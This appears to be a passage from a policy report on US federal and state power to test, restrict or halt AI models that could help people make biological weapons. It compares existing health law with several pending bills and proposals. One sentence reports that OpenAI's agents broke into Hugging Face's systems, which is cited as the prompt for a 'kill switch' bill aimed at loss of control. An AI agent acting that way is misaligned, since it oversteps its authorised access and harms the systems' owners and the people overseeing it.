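The table covers federal and state authority in the United States. "Clear" means a statute plainly supports a binding order or duty, or officials can act without one. "Contested" means officials have a serious legal argument but could lose in court, and "none" means they can only ask for cooperation. The table omits California's power to hold a developer to its own published promises, which applies at every stage.

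| Stage | Obtain information | Test the model | Require safeguards | Stop or reverse a release | Respond and compensate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests show uplift | Contested | None | Contested for foreign users, none for Americans | Contested for foreign users, none for Americans | Clear for preparing medicines |
| Model on sale | Clear for published summaries, contested for the rest | None | Contested for foreign users, none for Americans | Contested for foreign users, none for Americans | Clear for preparing medicines |
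| Flaw found | Contested | None | Contested for foreign users, none for Americans | Contested for foreign users, none for Americans | Clear for preparing medicines |
| Weights public | Contested | Clear, by downloading it | None | None | Clear for preparing medicines |
| Unexplained illness | Clear for health data, contested for the developer | Clear, by downloading it | None | None | Clear for the response |
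| Illness linked to the model | Clear | Clear for the weights, contested for the original chatbot | Contested for the company's service, none for downloaded copies | Contested for the company's service, none for downloaded copies | Clear for the response, contested for compensation |

#### A domestic release before any harm

The government has little power when an American company releases a lawful AI product to an American customer who has not yet committed a crime, because each existing law requires something missing from that situation. Disease-control law applies only when there is a disease, and the select agent rules cover only physical agents. Prosecutors would have to show that someone at the company knew of a plan to misuse the product. Sanctions and export controls require a foreign party.

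The Belfer Center's report finds no comprehensive federal system for reviewing models before release, reporting incidents or stopping a deployment. Voluntary arrangements can partly serve these functions when a company is large, well known and wants to stay on good terms with the White House. They are much less effective when a company refuses to cooperate or when the developer is a university group that CAISI has never contacted.

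#### Weights that are already public

A new law letting an agency recall a model would do little about published weights, because the agency could not find every copy or enforce its order abroad. Criminalizing possession of the weights would give police grounds to seize copies they found, but it would also make suspects of thousands of researchers and hobbyists who had downloaded the model.

The useful decisions come earlier, while the AI company still holds the only copy of the model, or later, when someone tries to use the model's advice to make a living organism. In this case, the last of those decisions was up to the company that sold the man the DNA he ordered, and no law required it to check his order.

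## What would Congress have to write?

Congress would have to let a named agency require tests of an AI model before release, and delay or stop the release if the results are bad enough. The agency would have to be able to act before there was a foreign customer, a crime or an illness. Several bills would do this, mostly through the Commerce Department. None had become law by early December 2026, and any still pending will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

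### Amending the health statutes

The simplest option would be to extend Section 262a to AI models that give substantial help in making a dangerous agent. That health law already binds private parties and provides for registration, inspections and fines. The amendment would have to mention software expressly. It would also have to cover agents that are not on the list, perhaps by using the definition in the biological weapons law, as the July 2026 research policy does.

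Section 262a requires people to register their possession, use and transfer of an agent. If Congress applied the same rules to model files, everyone who had downloaded an open-weight model would have to register, and a ban on transfers to unregistered people would end open release. A workable amendment would place duties on the developer before the first release and none on users.

An amendment to section 319 would close a narrower gap by letting the Secretary of Health and Human Services order a developer to suspend a model. Congress would need to let the Secretary act on a "significant potential" for an emergency, a phrase the section already uses for its emergency fund. Otherwise the Secretary might not be able to act until people had fallen ill. Congress would also have to add a penalty for developers who disobey and a firm end date, because Secretaries have kept renewing the opioid emergency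 since 2017. Even then, the Secretary could act only if somebody knew that the model was dangerous, and section 319 would still not require anyone to test it.

A more modest option is to require the health department to study the problem. The proposed *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* would have had the department's preparedness office, ASPR, assess whether AI, including open-source models, could help people develop new pathogens or weapons. Senators Edward Markey, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, announced it along with a companion bill (Office of Sen. Edward Markey, *Sens. Markey, Budd Announce Legislation to Assess Health Security Risks of AI*, 2023). ProPublica (2023) lists no action after the risk assessment bill was referred to the Senate health committee in July 2023, and it expired when that Congress ended.

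The bill would have made one health official responsible for asking the question, a responsibility no one clearly has now. But it would not have given ASPR the power to demand a model or a test result, so the office would have had to rely on public models and whatever companies chose to share. A bill in the current Congress, S. 4363, takes a similar approach. The Congressional Research Service cites it as an example of how Congress could use the next national biodefence assessment to examine engineered biology and ways to modernise the related legal authorities.

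### Bills that would create a reviewer for AI models

Senate bill S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, is a useful model because its text spells out the whole procedure. Senator Mitt Romney, a Republican, introduced it on 19 December 2024 with a bipartisan group of four colleagues. The bill died when that Congress ended two weeks later.

S. 5616 would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to deal only with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. Before releasing a model, its developer would have run an evaluation designed by the office and submitted the results with a written notice. The office could have reviewed the results, asked for more material and prohibited the release if it found the risks "insufficiently mitigated". Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would have faced up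 to 10 years in prison, and other violations would have carried fines of up to $1 million a day.

The bill had a serious flaw in that it gave the office 90 days for a review but did not require the developer to wait for the result. A company could have published the weights the same day it sent its notice, and a ban three months later would have been useless. The office might have fixed this by regulation, but a sentence in the statute requiring developers to wait would be safer.

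In September 2025 Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), or S. 2938, which he wrote with Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department and require developers to hand over their code, training data and weights on request. Developers could not release a covered model without taking part, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model even if it had performed alarmingly well in biology tests. The programme would gather evidence for a permanent system, which the department would have to propose to Congress within 360 days. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. A year later the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI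 bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

House members began with a lighter approach. The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft, would establish CAISI by statute, have it write voluntary standards and let it license private evaluators (Office of Rep. Trahan, *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*). It would also override state AI safety laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but "net-negative as written" because it would override so much state law.

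Its successor, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), followed on 23 July. The bill's duties increase with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would also improve incident reporting. Most biological misuse falls outside the state reporting rules until somebody is hurt, but *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of FRONTIER's four reporting triggers require no harm. Theft of a model's weights, for example, would be enough to trigger a report. The essay objects that the government would learn a great deal but could act only on large events.

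By early December the proposals had become much stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three: a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and a Republican. All three would place a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. MONITOR would require approval before every release of an advanced model. SAFE would station government evaluators inside AI companies and hold models to federal safety standards, while FRONTIER has no binding federal standards.

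In September, Senate negotiators were working on another draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

A separate House bill, limited to emergencies, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for refusing, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it days after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the bill's main example of an emergency is a loss of control. A chatbot that helps a terrorist doesn't fit that example, because it is under control and doing what its user wants. The department's cybersecurity agency would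 write the rules on which incidents count and could include biological misuse, but Congress would do better to name it in the bill.

### Proposals from outside Congress

The Belfer Center's August report covers more of the problem than any of these bills. Its framework would apply to AI models and automated laboratories, alone or in combination, that exceed set levels of computing power and biological capability. The combination matters because a model is more dangerous when it can direct robots to carry out its advice. A federal body such as CAISI would set the testing standards.

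The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, June 2026) proposed that large developers publish test results, hire independent evaluators and answer to a government agency. The agency could fine a developer, bar it from releasing further models until it had corrected a violation, and in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Anthropic would have to obey these rules itself, which gives the proposal some credibility, but a company that helps write its own rules will tend to choose duties it can already meet.

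| Proposal | Who would hold the power | What triggers it | What officials could order | Tasks it would help with | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amended section 262a | Health department | A model that helps people make dangerous agents | Registration, inspection, security measures | Information, safeguards, release | A drafting option |
| Amended section 319 | Health Secretary | An actual or potential emergency | Temporary suspension | Release | A drafting option |
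| AI and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act | ASPR | None, since the duty is continuous | Nothing from developers | Government's own knowledge | Died with the 2023–24 Congress |
| S. 5616 | Commerce | Planned release of a model above 10^26 operations | Evaluation, more information, a ban | Information, testing, safeguards, release | Died in January 2025 |
| S. 2938 | Energy | A computing threshold | Participation in tests, access to weights and data | Information, testing | Referred to committee |
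| "Kill switch" bill | Homeland Security | Emergencies such as loss of control | Shutdown or limits | Release | Introduced in July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Commerce | Size of developer and power of model | Independent evaluation, a block on dangerous models | Information, testing, release | July version introduced, since revised |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce | Any release of an advanced model | Refusal of approval | Testing, release | Announced on 3 December |
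| SAFE AI Act | Commerce | Failure to meet federal standards, or serious and immediate danger | Government tests, safeguards, a halt | Information, testing, safeguards, release | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's framework | An agency it does not name | Missing or poor evaluation, or a finding of significant risk | Fines, bans, limits on use | Information, testing, safeguards, release | Company proposal |
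| Belfer Center's framework | CAISI or a similar body | Computing power and biological capability | Tests, monitoring, incident reports | Information, testing, safeguards | Research proposal |

The second-to-last column does not include compensation. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, but following an attacker's instructions may not count as such an action. Neither S. 5616 nor Anthropic's framework proposes a fund for victims.

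### Computing power or tested capability?

A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply because a developer knows before a training run starts roughly how many operations it will take. But computing power is a crude measure of biological danger. S. 5616 covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic suggests 10^25, but only for companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. It concedes that training a dangerous model may come to require less computing power, and that a threshold based on capability may then make more sense.

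A capability threshold is based directly on the danger, but it is circular. Nobody knows whether the law covers a model until someone has tested it, and a developer whose model isn't covered has no duty to test. Congress could solve this with two stages of testing. An easily checked fact, such as the amount of computing power or the presence of certain pathogen data in training, would trigger a cheap first test. Only models that showed high capability on that test would face longer trials and possible limits on release.

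The statute would also have to say what uplift is measured against. S. 5616 used as its baseline a person's ability to create a threat "without access to a covered frontier artificial intelligence model". A developer therefore could not have excused its model by pointing to an equally dangerous rival of the same class, although the comparison Reflection used for Beam would allow this. But the baseline included smaller models and most design tools. As those improved, the measured uplift of a large model would have shrunk even if the model had become more dangerous.

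Many tests will be inconclusive. The 2025 bench trial, for example, could easily have missed a real effect. Officials could rarely act if the law required proof of uplift, but treating every uncertain result as dangerous would block almost every release. A sensible compromise is to let the agency require a larger or better test within a fixed time, and to let the release go ahead if the agency misses its own deadline.

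### Design tools and pathogen data

S. 5616 used one definition to cover both general-purpose models and design tools. It included models "designed to produce outputs relating to biology", but only if they passed the same compute threshold of 10^26 operations, which would have excluded almost all of them. Lowering the threshold for all models would cover many that have no connection to biology. A statute could instead revive the separate, lower threshold for biological models in President Biden's 2023 order.

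It would also make sense for Congress to set separate duties for developers of chatbots and developers of biological design tools. A university group with three programmers can't pay for months of outside testing the way a company behind a leading chatbot can. For most design tools, a short standard test and advance notice of publication might be enough, with tighter rules for the few that can design or improve viruses that infect people.

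Congress could also regulate the data. In 2026 Bloomfield and other researchers proposed access controls on dangerous pathogen data, which would apply before a design tool is trained. The Belfer Center wants a federal office to oversee biological data, controls based on how sensitive a dataset is, and more openness from developers about the biological data they train on. Scientists might have to prove who they are and what they are working on, and analyse the most sensitive data inside a secure system without copying it.

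This approach suits design tools because their abilities depend heavily on specialised data. But researchers restored some of Evo 2's missing ability with data on only 110 viruses, so controlling only huge databases would miss collections small enough to email. Controls also can't make public genomes secret again, so they would do the most good if applied to new measurements of what makes a virus more transmissible or better able to escape immunity.

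Restrictions could delay scientists who share such data to track outbreaks and design vaccines, and during an epidemic even a few days could matter. Some current legislation would instead make biological data easier to use. According to the Congressional Research Service, S. 4069 would have NIST set standards to make certain biological datasets ready for use in AI models. Congress could pursue both aims by specifying in the same bill which data should stay restricted.

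### A standing licence or an emergency order?

A standing licence requires the developer to show that a model is safe enough before releasing it. With emergency orders, developers can release models without prior approval, and the government must find the danger and act. Licensing catches more of the dangerous models but also delays harmless ones. Under S. 5616, a developer whose application was refused could have waited 95 days for the decision and another 90 for an appeal, by which time the model might have been out of date.

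The better choice depends on whether the release can be reversed. If a model stays on its developer's computers, officials can let it launch after a basic test and suspend it later. Published weights can't be recalled, so officials have to decide before the release. Congress could therefore require prior approval only for open-weight releases above the threshold, and rely on testing and emergency orders for the rest.

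That would be a real burden on open-weight developers, whose models researchers can study and adapt without permission. It would also do nothing about weights published abroad. S. 5616 covered any model accessible to users in the United States, but a foreign company with no American business could ignore a fine. The statute could let Commerce bind American companies that host such a model, but people could still download copies elsewhere.

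Drafters must also specify that publishing the weights of a model already on sale counts as a new release. The company in the Ohio case did this with its old model. S. 5616 defined deployment to include open release, so it probably required a second evaluation, but a company could have argued that its first evaluation met the requirement. The second evaluation should be harder than the first. Testers should assume that users will strip out the safeguards and train the model further on pathogen data, as researchers did with Evo 2.

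### Which department?

The health department knows far more about pathogens than any other likely regulator. CDC inspects the laboratories that handle them, and ASPR prepares for biological attacks. Neither has much experience testing AI models. The Commerce Department has AI testers at CAISI, but they rely on other agencies for much of their biological expertise.

Most of the bills assign the work to Commerce, and that seems right, because biologists can join an AI testing team more easily than a health agency can build such a team from nothing. S. 5616 had a practical way to bring in that expertise. The health department and seven other agencies would each have lent the new office at least one employee for a year or more, and the office's own staff would have had to include biotechnology experts. Congress could go further and require a written opinion from the health department before any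 order based on biological risk. The department would have to give that opinion within days to avoid causing further delay.

Money may matter more than the choice of department. CAISI's appropriation is $15 million a year, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), and the June draft would have authorised $100 million and higher pay for technical experts. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money. CAISI's parent, NIST, is already waiting for money to run the new DNA screening policy.

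The Energy Department has classified laboratories and long experience with weapons, which would help with the most sensitive tests. MONITOR and FRONTIER would instead rely on licensed private evaluators. These evaluators could grow faster than a government office, but the company under review might choose the most lenient one. Anthropic suggests that officials rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to high-stakes cases. Private firms would also need legal permission to handle controlled biological information, a requirement that already causes problems for foreign testers.

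### The case against regulating models

Opponents can argue that a file can't infect anyone by itself, since every biological attack also needs DNA, live pathogens, equipment and somebody to do the work. Officials can control those things whichever model the attacker used, and without working out how to measure how much it helped. On this view, Congress should pass a mandatory screening law first and may need little else.

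Spending on the response has a similar advantage. Better air filtration, stockpiled respirators and vaccines that companies can adapt quickly would save lives in an attack, and also in a natural pandemic, which is certain to come eventually. They would help even if the attacker used a model whose weights had been released and could not be recalled. Anthropic, which wants new duties for developers, agrees that such investments are worthwhile wherever the threat comes from, and the Belfer Center built its whole strategy on resilience.

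Regulation would also do harm. The models that might help design a virus also help design medicines, so a filter that blocks questions about viruses will block some about medicines. A cancer laboratory that loses access to a tool for six months can't easily prove what it would have discovered, so officials will tend to undercount the loss. They will be blamed for an attack but not for a drug that was never developed. Large companies can absorb the cost of compliance and may welcome it if it keeps smaller rivals out.

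The most troubling objection is that officials could misuse the law. Commerce's June letter to Anthropic showed how quickly they can act against one company, and Congress would be giving them a clearer and stronger version of that power. Conner lists even who has access to the administration's unpublished review framework as an open question. Officials could easily use "biological risk" as a pretext, because they can always call the evidence too dangerous to publish. The SAFE AI Act also reaches well beyond biology. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

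### Answers, and limits on the power

The argument for physical controls is a persuasive reason to put screening first if Congress can pass only one law, because screening still works after a model's weights have become public. But physical controls also have gaps, and a capable model could help an attacker find them. A vaccine takes time to make and distribute, and people die in the meantime. Testing the few most capable models before release costs little compared with an epidemic or with training the models.

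The harm to research depends on how broadly Congress writes the rule. A duty limited to a handful of companies and the riskiest design tools would not affect most laboratories. Approved scientists could keep access to a version with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic already allows for some of its models. The agency could also report each year how many releases it delayed and for how long, which would make the harm to research harder to ignore.

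Political abuse is already possible because officials can pressure a company without publishing a standard or giving reasons, and refusing to legislate would leave that unchanged. A statute could bind officials as well as companies, but some current drafts do this badly. S. 5616 offered an appeal only to the Secretary of Commerce, who supervises the official who imposed the ban. A company could probably still have sued under general administrative law, but the bill set no timetable for the court.

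Anthropic offers stronger protections, which legislators could combine:

- The agency would have to ask a court for any remedy. If a catastrophe were imminent it could act first, and the order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.
- It would have to treat models of equal capability alike and ignore anything unrelated to their risks.
- It could act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant risk, and never on its own view of the danger.

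The last of these goes too far for biology, because the agency could do nothing if CAISI's testers found serious uplift that the company and its paid evaluator had both missed. A court hearing is a better safeguard, because a judge can examine the government's evidence in private and ask why officials singled out one company. The law should let the agency rely on its own tests if it has published the criteria in advance. The agency could keep the test questions secret, since good questions for testing whether a model can help make a weapon would partly show people how to make one.

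Congress would also need to set time limits carefully. Fourteen days might be enough to keep a dangerous model offline while a judge considers the case, and any extension should require new evidence and the court's approval. Even a short order could ruin a product launch, so a company may give in to an unjustified threat without suing, as companies did in June. If the agency had to report every order and every formal request for delay to Congress, such threats would at least be visible.

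The SAFE AI Act shows why the order of these steps matters. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the Act's emergency power as "targeted" and outlines civil penalties. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Secretary of Commerce would get that power almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. During that time, the Secretary could probably halt a model before the government had set the standards for judging it. Congress could close that gap by writing a temporary standard for biological risk into the Act and requiring a court to confirm any early order within days.
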